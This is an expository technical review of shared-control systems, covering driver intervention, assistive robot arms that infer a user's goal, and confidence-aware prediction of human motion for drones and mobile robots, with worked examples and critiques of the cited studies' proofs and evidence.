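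The utility function can also score a path that ends in a collision as highly as one that avoids it. Suppose the driver's path is well clear of everything until the last fifth of its positions, where it touches a parked car. Its average safety score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, compared with 1 for a backup path that avoids the car. If the backup path runs through places about 37% as likely as those on the driver's path, it loses 0.1 × log(1/0.37) ≈ 0.1 on the intention score. The two paths then have about equal utility, so CARPAL neither intervenes nor warns the driver. The test would not have counted this as a missed intervention, because the backup path's utility was no higher.

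CARPAL also predicts the variances, using a network trained on the same careful driving as the forecasts. In an unfamiliar scene, the network may therefore predict a small variance for a forecast that is badly wrong. In the test, decisions based on the estimated values were nearly as good as decisions based on values calculated from the paths, which is encouraging for scenes that resemble the training data. Other systems compare a person's recent movements with the forecast and rely less on the forecast when the two disagree, but CARPAL has no such check.

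### An uncertainty bound that does not hold

Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that the system's overall uncertainty stays within a limit. They measure uncertainty by differential entropy, which for a bell curve with standard deviation σ is ln(σ√(2π)) + ½. H is the utility of the driver's path, P is that of the backup path, and U is that of whichever path the system follows. They claim that the entropy of U is at most the entropy of H plus the entropy of P. The paper adds an allowance for errors in the learned estimates, which the following check ignores.

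The claim can fail when the system always leaves the driver in control. U is then the same as H, so the claim is true only if the entropy of P is zero or more. But the entropy of a bell curve is negative whenever its standard deviation is below about 0.24. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for the driver and 0.1 for the backup plan, their entropies are 0.73 and −0.88. The claimed upper limit on the entropy of U is then −0.16, but the actual entropy is 0.73. The limit implies a standard deviation of at most 0.21, when the true one is 0.5.

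The mistake is a step in the proof that assumes a certain entropy can't be negative. That holds for discrete quantities, such as the result of a dice roll, but not for continuous ones, such as utility. A correct bound is much simpler. For any given set of estimates, the rule follows either the driver or the backup plan, so the variance of the result can't exceed the larger of their two variances. The mistake doesn't change the experimental results, because the decision rule never uses the bound. But the original bound can't be relied on, and it is most misleading when the backup plan is very predictable and the driver is not.

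### Intervening, warning or waiting

The system can choose among these actions by comparing their expected losses, as in the braking example. Suppose a collision has a loss of 1,000, taking over a loss of 5 and a warning a loss of 1. Suppose also that the backup plan leads to a collision 1% of the time, and that a warned driver avoids the collision 60% of the time. If the chance of a collision is *p* when the system does nothing, the expected loss is 1,000*p* for doing nothing, 1 + 400*p* for warning the driver, and 5 + 10 = 15 for taking over.

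| Chance of a crash | Do nothing | Warn | Take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.4 | 15 |
| 2% | 20 | 9 | 15 |
| 50% | 500 | 201 | 15 |

Warning is the best action when the risk of a crash is between about 0.17% and 3.5%, and taking over is best above that. Doubt about the backup plan still matters because it raises the expected loss from taking over. If the plan led to a collision 10% of the time, that loss would be 105, and taking over would be worthwhile only above a 26% risk. Doubt about the driver is included in the estimated chance of a crash, so a more dangerous driver never makes the system less likely to act.

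This comparison leaves out time. If the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, 30 metres from a stopped vehicle, and the automation can stop it in 16 metres, the system can wait another 0.9 seconds before it has to act. The driver may brake in that time, which would make intervention unnecessary. A warning has to come earlier than an intervention because the driver needs time to respond. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver would cover 22.5 metres before braking, so even a hard stop would take 38.5 metres. At 30 metres the system can therefore no longer rely on a warning, though it can still wait briefly before taking over.

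CARPAL issues a warning in doubtful cases, no matter how much time is left. A warning suits these cases well when there is plenty of time, but with only a second left it may achieve little more than doing nothing. Huang and colleagues did not measure how the time left affects a warning's usefulness, because their test scored only whether the system took over and counted a warning as no action.

### Tests with a person in control

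Recorded drives can't show how a driver responds when the system steps in. Huang and colleagues left closed-loop tests, in which the system's actions affect what happens next, to future work. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that such tests could give different results. In *Probabilistic Risk Metrics for Navigating Occluded Intersections*, McGill, Rosman and colleagues (2019) had an expert operator drive a one-tenth-scale car by remote control through a left turn across traffic. Buildings hid part of the view, and the operator saw only the images from the car's cameras.

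The system divides each lane into short segments and multiplies the chance that a car is in each segment by the chance that such a car would cause an incident, including a near miss. The sum over all segments is the risk of entering the intersection. The system assigns some chance of a car to segments it can't observe, so a blocked view alone raises the risk. If the total is above 0.02, the system slows the car to a stop before the intersection while it gathers more observations. A simpler aid, used for comparison, stopped the car unless the aid detected a large enough gap in traffic.

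| | Turns without contact |
|---|---|
| Operator alone | 90% of 20 |
| Operator with the risk-based aid | 85% of 20 |
| Operator with the gap-based aid | 65% of 20 |

The risk-based aid did better than the gap-based one by four turns, a difference that could easily be chance with so few trials. It did not do better than the operator alone. The results differed with what the operator controlled. When the operator set only the speed and the computer steered, the success rate was 90% without help, 100% with the risk-based aid and 80% with the gap-based aid. When the operator also steered, both aids did worse than no aid, and the success rate was 80% without help, 70% with the risk-based aid and 60% with the gap-based one.

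McGill and colleagues attribute this to a lack of coordination between the system, which changed the speed, and the operator, who steered. Drivers steer through a turn based on the speed they expect, so if the automation slows the car halfway through, the steering may no longer fit. The system can therefore cause trouble even when it estimates the risk correctly, and a test that scores each decision separately would not reveal this. These were small trials with model cars and an expert operator, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary drivers.

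Schwarting and colleagues' controller avoids this conflict by adjusting steering and speed together. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) applies minimal intervention to changing lanes and tests it with data recorded on the I-80 freeway in California. In one comparison, the automated effort ratio was 0.51, which the paper presents as evidence that the driver keeps authority. If the ratio is the automation's share of the control effort, as the name suggests, the automation supplied about half of it, which is a lot for a system meant to intervene as little as possible. The driver in that comparison was a mathematical model fitted to recorded lane changes, so the result does not show how a person would react to sharing the controls.

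*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) reports measurements of how people steer, brake and accelerate in a full-scale driving simulator during the first seconds after they take back control from automation. The paper focuses on these seconds because the driver's state of mind is changing quickly and the risk is higher. They also matter for a system like CARPAL, because every intervention ends with the driver taking control again. Training a predictor only on uninterrupted driving leaves out what people do at that moment.

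*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) sets out what better evidence would require. Researchers would record conditions on the road and in the cabin, what the system did, how quickly the driver responded and what happened afterwards. In simulators, they would randomly vary the content and timing of messages so that they could trace differences in outcomes to the messages. They would also test on new drivers and on kinds of intervention absent from the training data. The records would have to include moments when the system withheld a message. Otherwise, researchers could see that a driver braked after a warning but would have no comparable cases to show whether the driver would have braked anyway.

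## Robot arms that help a user whose goal they must guess

CARPAL doesn't intervene in the driving until the predicted path looks worse than the backup plan. A robot arm that helps someone pick up a cup may instead add its own motion throughout the task, so a wrong guess about the goal can affect every movement. The person steers with a joystick or another limited input and doesn't say which object they want. These inputs are often noisy, and a joystick usually controls fewer directions of movement than the arm has, so steering without help is slow and some grasps are impossible. A robot that works out which object the person wants can supply the missing movements. The predictor estimates the intended object, and the decision layer sets how much of the motion comes from the robot.

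### Guessing the object from the path so far

The simplest predictor picks the object nearest to the hand. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, compared it with one that also uses the starting point. The second predictor multiplies each object's initial probability by

exp(−[cost of the path so far + cost of the best route from here to the object − cost of the best route from the start to the object])

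and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If cost means distance, the bracket is the length of the detour the user would be making if they wanted that object.

Suppose the hand has moved 30 cm. A cup is now 30 cm away and was 40 cm from the start, so reaching it this way takes 60 cm, a detour of 20 cm. A bottle is now 40 cm away and was 69 cm from the start, so reaching it takes 70 cm, a detour of 1 cm. If both objects were equally likely at first and each 10 cm of detour makes a movement about 2.7 times less likely, the bottle now has a probability of 87%, although the cup is nearer.

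On recorded movements, the path-based predictor identified the right object for a significantly larger share of the time. The test favoured it because the user always had to reach for the farther of two objects, but Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that it would have done better without this advantage too. When one object stands directly behind another, the predictor rates both as equally likely until the hand reaches the front one, because a straight path is not a detour to either. Some people also moved the arm one joint at a time, which can look like a detour whichever object they want.

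### Blending two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa combine the user's command U with the robot's command P in a method called policy blending:

command = (1 − α) · U + α · P

The robot's share, α, lies between 0 and 1 and normally rises with confidence in the predicted goal. Blending corrects shaky or imprecise input when the prediction is right, but when it is wrong, the result depends heavily on α. For example, the wanted object may be to the left, so the user pushes left at −1 while the robot pushes right at +1 towards the wrong object.

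| α | Command | Arm's movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4 | Slowly towards the right object |
| 0.5 | 0 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = +0.8 | Quickly towards the wrong object |

Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, apart from contrived exceptions, a user can always find some input that frees an arm stuck in one place. The proof doesn't guarantee that the arm will then go where the user wants. At α = 0.9, every input between −1 and +1 produces a command between +0.8 and +1, so the user can't turn the arm around until the prediction or the confidence changes.

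The confidence may change in the wrong direction. One measure that Dragan and Srinivasa use is 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is a distance beyond which confidence is zero. For example, D could be 100 cm and α could equal the confidence, with d measured from the arm, as a joystick system might do. If the wrong object is 60 cm away, α is 0.4 and the command is −0.2, so the arm moves away from the object and the robot's share shrinks. At 40 cm, α is 0.6 and the command is +0.2, so the arm moves closer to the wrong object, which raises α further.

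When a user pushes against the robot, that is evidence that its prediction is wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa found that this conflict appears early enough in the movement to detect. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for letting people correct a robot's learned behaviour while it runs, gives the person more control when their commands differ from the robot's, when the robot's policy is uncertain or when the person pushes hard. It also smooths the change so that the person has time to react. MCAS had no comparable rule. But the user may be the one who is mistaken. If their hand slips while the robot is heading for the right object, the same rule reduces help when it would be useful.

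### Timid and aggressive help

How quickly α should rise depends partly on people, so Dragan and Srinivasa tested two settings with eight students. The timid setting increased the robot's share of control with its confidence but never gave it full control. The aggressive setting let the robot take over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. The students guided the arm with body movements, tracked by a camera system, and tried to grasp one of two objects. Some objects were easy to reach, and others were at the limit of what the interface allowed. In half the trials, the researchers gave the robot the correct goal. In the other half, they made it predict the wrong goal until the user's input came closer to the right one.

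| Task and prediction | Quicker setting |
|---|---|
| Easy, right | About equal |
| Hard, right | Aggressive, for every user |
| Easy, wrong | Timid |
| Hard, wrong | Timid |

The average task took about 28 seconds. Tasks took 30.1 seconds longer when the robot predicted wrongly than when it predicted correctly, and aggressive help took 19.4 seconds longer than timid help overall. That overall difference is a poor guide to a real system, because the robot was wrong half the time in the study and a real one should be wrong less often. Dragan and Srinivasa calculate that aggressive help is more efficient if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases. At 16%, the time saved in 84 correct cases equals the time lost in 16 wrong ones, so each wrong case loses about five times as much time as a correct one saves.

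The 16% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only eight users, and it depends on an even mix of easy and hard tasks. On easy tasks, aggressive help saved almost no time when it was right, so even rare errors could make it slower on average. A robot that can estimate how hard a task is for its user could take over more readily on hard tasks. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) likewise conclude in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in both itself and the user, and on who the user is.

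The students mostly preferred whichever kind of help was faster, with a correlation of 0.66. Some preferred timid help on easy tasks even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's motion during aggressive help without realising that they were no longer steering. That is pleasant while the robot is right, but a user who hasn't noticed that the robot is steering may be slow to correct its mistakes.

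According to *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021), a blending rule still has to avoid both extremes while relying on a noisy confidence estimate, and people end up fighting help that goes against their intentions.

### Helping before the goal is known

Blending toward a single predicted object gives little help until one object stands out, which may take a long time on a crowded table. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, keep a probability for every object instead. For each possible movement *a*, their system calculates

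Q(a) = Σ P(g) · Q_g(a)

where P(g) is the probability that the user wants object *g*, and Q_g(a) is the cost of making the movement and then completing the task in the best way for *g*. The system favours movements with a low total, and it adds a penalty for departing from the user's command.

Suppose two cups stand 40 cm ahead of the hand, one 20 cm to the left and the other 20 cm to the right. The table gives the distance that remains after the hand moves 10 cm, not counting the penalty.

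| Movement | If the user wants the left cup | If the user wants the right cup | Average at 50% each | Average at 80% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 36.1 cm | 36.1 cm | 36.1 cm | 36.1 cm |
| Towards the left cup | 34.7 cm | 39.5 cm | 37.1 cm | 35.7 cm |

When the cups are equally likely, moving straight ahead is better and brings the hand closer to both, so the robot can start helping immediately, before it knows which cup the user wants. As the left cup becomes more likely, the best direction turns gradually towards it. If the hand is already directly between the cups, no movement helps with both, so the robot doesn't help until one cup becomes more likely. Its help then grows with the difference in probability, much as in blending.

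Javdani and colleagues calculate the probability of each goal only from the user's inputs at each position. If they used the arm's whole path, the robot's own movement towards a likely object would count as evidence that the user wanted that object.

#### What the approximation leaves out

An exact solution would take far too much computation because it would have to consider every input the user might give later and what each would reveal about the goal. Hindsight optimisation, the approximation in the paper's title, evaluates each movement as if the true goal will become known at the next step, so it never rates a movement higher for revealing the goal.

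This matters when one bottle stands behind another. A small movement to the side would put the bottles in different directions, so the user's next push would help show which one the user wants. An exact planner might choose this movement despite the slight delay, but hindsight optimisation counts only the extra distance. It would also never ask which bottle the user wants. Javdani and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the user keeps providing information by steering, and because repeated questions would probably be frustrating. In their experiments, they also simplified the cost calculation by assuming that the user would stop steering and the robot would finish the task alone.

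The method can still fail when the probabilities are wrong. If the predictor assigns 95% probability to the wrong cup, that cup dominates the average, and the robot pushes towards it almost as if it were the only cup.

#### Faster, but not better liked

Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. Each person grasped every object once with the new method and once with blending. The new method was significantly faster and needed significantly less input from the user. Part of the gain may come from giving help earlier, because the blending system used the distance-based confidence measure and gave no help at the starting position. A blending system with a different confidence measure might have narrowed the gap.

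Javdani and colleagues expected users to prefer the new, faster method, but the average rating leaned toward blending, at 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method). The difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that people generally prefer blending, but it doesn't support the expected preference either. One participant disliked the feeling that the robot had "a mind of it's own".

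The recordings suggest why users were split. Some people who liked the new method let the robot do most of the work and used the joystick only to guide it to the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, apparently because they wanted to approach the object differently. So the robot can identify the right goal but move toward it in a way the user doesn't want, and probabilities over objects do not capture that error. Experience may also matter, since one user disliked the method at first but came to prefer it slightly.

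*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) cites a later feeding study that also found gains in efficiency. The paper itself presents an automatic search for scenarios in which a shared-control system performs worst, using hindsight optimisation as a test case. This search can look for failures that ten people grasping three objects on a table would be unlikely to encounter.

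### When the wanted object is not on the list

All of these predictors choose from a list of goals, and their probabilities add up to one even if the true goal is missing from the list. Suppose the list contains a cup and a bowl, but the user wants a spoon. The user's path is a 40 cm detour if the goal is the cup, 80 cm if it is the bowl and 1 cm if it is the spoon. With the detour formula from the earlier example and equal starting probabilities, the predictor gives these results.

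| Object | Probability without the spoon on the list | Probability with the spoon on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 98% | 2% |
| Bowl | 2% | Less than 0.1% |
| Spoon | None | 98% |

The 98% for the cup means only that the path fits the cup much better than the bowl. It fits neither well, but rescaling the probabilities removes that information. A blending system would treat the 98% as high confidence and push towards the cup. Averaging costs over all the goals doesn't help, because every goal in the average is wrong.

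The robot can detect the problem by checking how well the most likely goal explains the user's inputs, without comparing it with the others. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) estimates a separate confidence for each goal and uses the confidence for the most likely one to set how much control the user keeps. In the spoon example, someone who wanted the cup would be unlikely to take a 40 cm detour, so the confidence should be low and the user should keep most of the control.

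Adding "none of these" to the list would have a similar effect. If the designer gives that entry the same weight as an object with a 20 cm detour, the cup's probability falls from 98% to about 12%. The weight is hard to choose because too high a value makes the robot stop helping users who steer badly. A low-confidence rule has the same weakness. People who have a tremor or move one joint at a time may need help more than most users, but the robot would withdraw it if their path fit no goal well, even when the right object is on the list.

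### Vision-language models that offer to take over

Newer systems use vision-language models, which are trained on images and text, to work out goals from camera images. In *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025), one model lists the plausible actions in a scene, such as pouring pasta into a pot, and a second picks the one that best fits the user's recent movements. This removes the need for a fixed list of objects, but the first model can still leave out the right action, and the robot can carry out only the types of action in its skill library.

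CASPER runs the second model several times in parallel and makes a suggestion only if enough of the answers agree. The user hears the suggestion and accepts or rejects it with a key, and keeps steering without interference until then. A wrong guess therefore only interrupts the user, provided that they notice the mistake and reject it, whereas in a blending system it moves the arm.

Thirteen able-bodied people tested CASPER on a mobile robot with tasks that involved a shelf, toys and a door. A task counted as a success if the user finished it within a time limit.

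| Method | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| User alone | 76% | 256 s |
| Help based on the nearest object | 40% | 248 s |
| Help based on the history of movements | 45% | 253 s |
| CASPER | 89% | 219 s |

The two simpler predictors did much worse than no help. In separate tests, such predictors made mistakes like choosing to pour pasta into a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved closer to the box. CASPER outperformed the user alone by a smaller but statistically significant margin. Users did not rate their own performance significantly higher with CASPER, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its occasional wrong guesses.

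The agreement check lowered the share of wrong predictions regardless of how much movement history the model received. But the runs use the same model and receive the same images, so they can fail together, as the 737's two vanes could. Suppose each of five runs has a 20% chance of giving the same wrong answer, and the system requires four to agree. The system then makes a wrong offer about 0.7% of the time if the errors are independent, and 20% of the time if all five runs always make the error together. The true rate is probably between the two.

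In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model called VIM to describe what the operator is doing and why, for example "pick up the apple" and "put the apple on the plate". The operator reads the predicted purpose and, if it is right, approves it as an instruction for a second model that moves the arm. This approval is the only safeguard against a wrong guess, because VIM has no calibrated measure of confidence. Jia and colleagues do not report how often operators rejected its predictions.

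VIM's error rate is also hard to work out from its test results. On recorded robot tasks, its descriptions of the purpose had an average similarity of 0.82 to the correct ones, compared with at most 0.56 for other models. In another test, the correct description was among the 10 closest matches out of 539 in 79% of cases. Some of the other 21% may be harmless differences in wording, and some of the 79% may name the wrong object.

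A version of VIM given only the first image from each camera and a record of completed actions still scored 0.79, so much of the model's score does not come from watching the operator's current movement. The likely next task is apparently easy to guess in many scenes. This helps VIM on average, but it makes the score a poor guide to performance in scenes with several equally plausible goals, where the model must use the operator's movement to tell which one is intended.

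In real tests with five tasks and five trials of each, VIM reduced the time people spent steering by 35% compared with GPT-4o in the same role, and by 40% compared with GPT-5.6 Luna. It took about 0.7 seconds to answer, while the other two took between 1.9 and 3.5. Many of these movements last only a few seconds, so an answer that takes more than two seconds can be out of date. Less steering doesn't always make the task finish sooner, because the model that moves the arm is slower than a skilled operator.

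*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the guessing by having the user state the task aloud. The robot makes the large reaching movements by itself and asks the user to step in when it is about to touch or handle something, because the kind of model that controls it tends to fail there. The user's input then adjusts the robot's motion without replacing it. Song and colleagues report higher success rates than the robot achieved alone and less effort than steering by hand. The robot asks for help because it may fail to carry out the task, even when the goal is certain.

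## Robots that lower their trust in a model of human motion when it fails

The robot arm with no spoon on its list of goals was badly wrong about what the user wanted, and its probabilities gave no sign of this. A robot moving among people can make the same mistake. It may predict that someone will walk straight to the door when the person is about to turn aside for something the robot can't detect. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) proposed that the robot keep its model of the person, check it continually against what the person does, and spread its predictions out when the two disagree. They tried this with a quadcopter, a small four-rotor drone, flying near a walking person.

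### A probability for every step

The model gives each action a person could take a probability proportional to exp(βQ). Q scores how well the action serves the goal the robot assumes the person has, and β sets how strongly Q affects the probability. For the quadcopter, Q is minus the total distance the person would walk if they took this step and then went straight to the goal, so each extra metre lowers Q by 1. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula for the robot arm penalised detours in much the same way, but had no adjustable β.

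Suppose the goal is 4 metres away, and the person takes a half-metre step either straight towards it or straight away from it. A step towards the goal leaves 3.5 metres, so Q = −(0.5 + 3.5) = −4. A step away leaves 4.5 metres, so Q = −5. Rescaling the two values of exp(βQ) so that they add up to one gives

chance of a step away = e^(−β) / (1 + e^(−β))

This is 0.7% if β is 5 and 47.5% if β is 0.1. At β = 0, the model assigns all actions the same probability.

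Researchers usually call β the rationality coefficient and take a low value to mean that a person acts almost at random. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as the robot's confidence in its model. If someone walks around a puddle that the robot doesn't know about, the person is acting sensibly, but the robot's model predicts their motion badly. The robot should then use a low β, whatever the reason for the detour.

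### What one surprising step does

The robot does not know β at first, so it keeps a probability for each of several possible values. After each observed action, it multiplies each probability by how likely the action was under that value of β, then rescales the results so they add up to one. The table shows this update for β = 5 and β = 0.1, which start out equally likely, after the person steps away from the goal.

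| | β = 5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the step | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a step away | 0.67% | 47.5% |
| Product | 0.33% | 23.8% |
| Belief after rescaling | 1.4% | 98.6% |

The predicted chance of another step away is now 0.014 × 0.0067 + 0.986 × 0.475, or about 47%. With β fixed at 5, it would stay at 0.7% no matter how often the person stepped away.

The robot regains confidence in the model more slowly than it loses it. A step towards the goal has a 99% chance under β = 5 and a 52% chance under β = 0.1, so it is only weak evidence for the higher value. In this example, the person has to take seven such steps before the robot's belief in β = 5 is above 50% again.

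A long run of good predictions can also make the robot too slow to lower its trust in the model. After 20 steps towards the goal, the belief in β = 5 would be so strong that one step away would leave it at 99.98%, and it would take three to bring it below 50%. To prevent this, Fisac and colleagues let the belief drift back towards an even split before each new observation, which gives old evidence less weight. If it moves 5% of the way each time, the belief in β = 5 levels off at about 95% before each new observation, and a single step away from the goal brings it down to 22%.

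The drift also makes the robot more cautious before the person does anything surprising. At a 95% belief in β = 5, the predicted chance of a step away is about 3%, compared with 0.7% if the robot were certain that β = 5. A planner that limits the chance of collision to 1% would therefore avoid the spot half a metre behind the person.

### From the prediction to a flight path

To predict several steps ahead, the robot starts with the person's current position, spreads the probability over the places each possible step leads to, and repeats this for every later moment. In the example, two more half-metre steps give these probabilities.

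| Position after two more steps | β fixed at 5 | β inferred after the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre nearer the goal | 98.7% | 28.5% |
| Same place as now | 1.3% | 49.2% |
| 1 metre farther from the goal | 0.004% | 22.3% |

The planner rejects any point on a flight path where the chance of a collision at that moment is above 1%. With β fixed at 5, it would let the quadcopter fly through the space a metre behind the person, but with the inferred β the quadcopter has to take another route or wait.

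In this system, a collision means that the quadcopter is inside a square 0.3 metres wide centred on the person, at any height. The quadcopter doesn't follow its planned path exactly, because wind pushes it and it can't change speed instantly. Fisac and colleagues build on FaSTrack, an earlier planning method that calculates in advance the largest possible distance between the planned and actual positions, given a limit on the disturbances. This distance, called the tracking-error bound, is represented as a box around the planned position. If the box were 0.2 metres wide, the planner would have to count any position of the person within a 0.5-metre-wide square around the planned position as a possible collision, which is almost three times the area.

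"Probabilistically safe" therefore combines a worst-case limit for the drone with a probability for the person. The limit holds as long as the disturbances stay within the assumed range, but the probability is no more accurate than the model of the person.

The collision estimate is also too low. The exact chance of a collision somewhere along a path takes too long to calculate, so the planner uses the chance at the single most dangerous moment. Suppose a path has ten moments with a 0.9% chance each. The total chance is 0.9% if the same few possible walks cause all ten collisions, and 9% if different walks cause each one. The planner accepts the path in both cases because it compares only the 0.9% with its 1% limit. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic and argue that constant replanning makes up for it, since the robot can leave a path as the danger grows.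 That is reasonable for a slow drone with room to turn, but replanning doesn't guarantee that the chance of a collision stays within the 1% limit.

The 2018 paper nevertheless describes its flight paths as guaranteed to be collision-free with arbitrarily high probability. The journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), claims this only "to a good approximation".

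### Replayed walks and a real quadcopter

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues used motion-capture cameras to record 48 walks by 16 people, divided among three situations. They replayed each walk in a simulation while a quadcopter flew to its own goal. One version of the quadcopter kept β at 0.05, another kept it at 10, and the third inferred it.

| Situation | Closest distance to the person | Flight time |
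|---|---|---|
| Straight walk to a goal the robot knew | About the same for all three | About the same |
| Same walk, with a coffee spill the robot did not know about | Largest with inferred β | Shortest with inferred β |
| Walk to two known goals, then to an unknown one | About the same | Several seconds shorter with inferred β |

In the coffee spill scenario, the robot with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people and took longer than the one that inferred β, although a cautious robot is usually expected to be safer and slower than a confident one. A likely explanation is that low confidence in this model means predicting that the person will choose each step almost at random, not that they could be anywhere. Someone who moves that way mostly stays near the starting point, so a robot with a permanently low β underestimates how far a person who is walking somewhere will get.

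Fisac and colleagues point out that the fixed values were extremes. They did not test a value in between, such as 1, so the results do not show that inferring β is better than using one sensible fixed value. The walks were also recordings, so the people in them could not step aside for the drone or be startled by it. The method assumes that people don't react to the robot, and this test could not show what happens when they do.

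The team also flew a real Crazyflie, a quadcopter that fits in one hand, around a walking person. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues report a similar demonstration, in which the drone operated safely. These flights show that the calculations run fast enough on real equipment. Neither paper presents them as a measure of how often the drone would hit someone.

### What a low β leaves out

A low-confidence model treats a person's steps as close to random, so over longer horizons it can underestimate the chance that they keep walking in one direction. In the example, suppose the person has changed their mind and walks steadily away from the old goal. The model gives each further step in that direction a chance of about 47%, but seven in a row a chance of only 0.5%. If each step takes half a second, the person will be 3.5 metres away in three and a half seconds, and the planner would accept a path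 through that spot. The prediction improves as the person approaches it, so a robot that can stop quickly will usually be fine, but a fast or heavy one may by then be unable to stop in time.

In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) found a related failure in a predictor that infers the person's goal and has no β. The predictor allowed for two goals, and the person walked straight between them. Because the predictor gave too little probability to the space in the middle, the robot collided with the person in simulation. Their alternative uses the probabilities only to sort actions into likely and unlikely. The robot then avoids every place that a series of likely actions could lead to, even if the whole series is improbable. With a cut-off of 10%, a step away with a probability of 47% would count as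 likely, so the robot would still avoid the place 3.5 metres behind the person. The robot must avoid a larger area, however, and the planner no longer has information about which parts of it are most dangerous.

Some behaviour has zero probability in the model whatever the value of β. The quadcopter's predictor models people as either standing still or walking at about 1 metre per second, and it adjusts that speed using a running average of recent measurements. Someone who breaks into a run at 3 metres per second will be 6 metres away after two seconds, but a prediction based on the old speed gives zero probability to any place more than 2 metres away, and lowering β only redistributes probability within those 2 metres.

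A low β also doesn't indicate why the model failed. β falls in the same way when a person steps around a spill as when someone paces about on the phone, so the robot predicts the same scattered steps for both. But the person avoiding the spill will soon be back on course, while the one on the phone may turn in any direction. The next person probably won't pace about, but they will probably step around the spill too, and the robot will have learned nothing about it from the first person.

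The robot can separate some of these cases by keeping joint probabilities over goals and values of β. If someone turns from one known goal towards another, the new goal explains the movement well and β can stay high. β falls only when no goal on the list fits. Fisac and colleagues suggest using such a fall as a signal to re-estimate the rest of the model when doing so continually would take too much computation. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that fitting β to people's behaviour is useful, but warns against describing all human behaviour by β alone. People also make systematic errors, which are often easier to predict than random ones.

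### How soon the robot reacts

With this method, the robot can't lower its trust in the model until the person does something to which the model assigns a low probability. In the example, that takes one half-metre step. More frequent measurements would not help much, because the person would move only a few centimetres between them, so each would provide less evidence.

An automated car that reacts only after a prediction starts to fail can still be early enough to avoid a crash. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) adds model confidence to Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts a vehicle's motion partly from the vehicles around it. In one scene, an automated car approaches an intersection at 21 metres per second with the right of way. Another car starts to pull out while the cars beside it stay behind the stop line. The network predicts that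 this car will stop too, because its neighbours are stationary. With the confidence check, the automated car detects the conflict 47.8 metres before the line. Without it, the car detects the conflict at 5.83 metres and crashes despite braking as hard as it can.

The difference is about two seconds of travel. Stopping within 47.8 metres takes a deceleration of 4.6 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary braking, while stopping within 5.83 metres would take 38, far more than tyres can provide. This is a single scene, but the mistake resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software repeatedly predicted that a walking woman would stand still. If the software had kept her earlier positions, a check like this would have had several failed predictions to use.

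Regaining confidence may take much longer. Bansal and colleagues calculated how long this takes for a predictor that chooses between a person who walks straight ahead and one who moves in random directions. The predictor starts 90% sure that the person is moving randomly and has to become 90% sure that they are walking straight. This takes 3.2 seconds if the person follows the expected line exactly, and 11.2 seconds if they keep veering 15 degrees to one side. At 1 metre per second, a person walks 11 metres in that time, about three times the width of the quadcopter's flight space. A robot could therefore stay cautious for a whole encounter with someone who was easy to predict. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, extend this calculation to other learning rules, so that a designer can find the slowest case before the robot meets anyone.

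### A faster version for several people

The original method calculates a probability for every place the person could reach, which limited its demonstrations to slow robots and one or two people. The quadcopter's planner allowed at most 0.25 metres per second in each direction. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full calculation with 8,192 simulated copies of the person. Each copy draws its own goal and β from the robot's current beliefs and takes random steps based on them. The copies' final positions form the prediction. A graphics processor can move all the copies at once.

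The table shows how long a ten-step prediction for one person takes. In that time, a person walking at 1.42 metres per second and a robot coming the other way at 1 metre per second get closer by the distance in the last column.

| Program | Time | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, plain Python | 2.493 s | 6.0 m |
| Ordinary processor, compiled | 0.229 s | 0.55 m |
| Graphics processor, compiled | 0.008 s | 0.02 m |

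Lu and colleagues claim a speed-up of 300 times, comparing the top and bottom rows. A fairer comparison is with the compiled program on an ordinary processor, which gives a speed-up of about 29 times. That is still a large practical gain, since half a metre is more than the width of a person.

In tests, the system ran on a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room where people walked between randomly chosen goals. With five people and 21 possible goals, it updated its predictions 11 times a second and the robot averaged 0.7 metres per second. With two people and a different planner, it updated them 45 times a second and the robot reached 1.1 metres per second.

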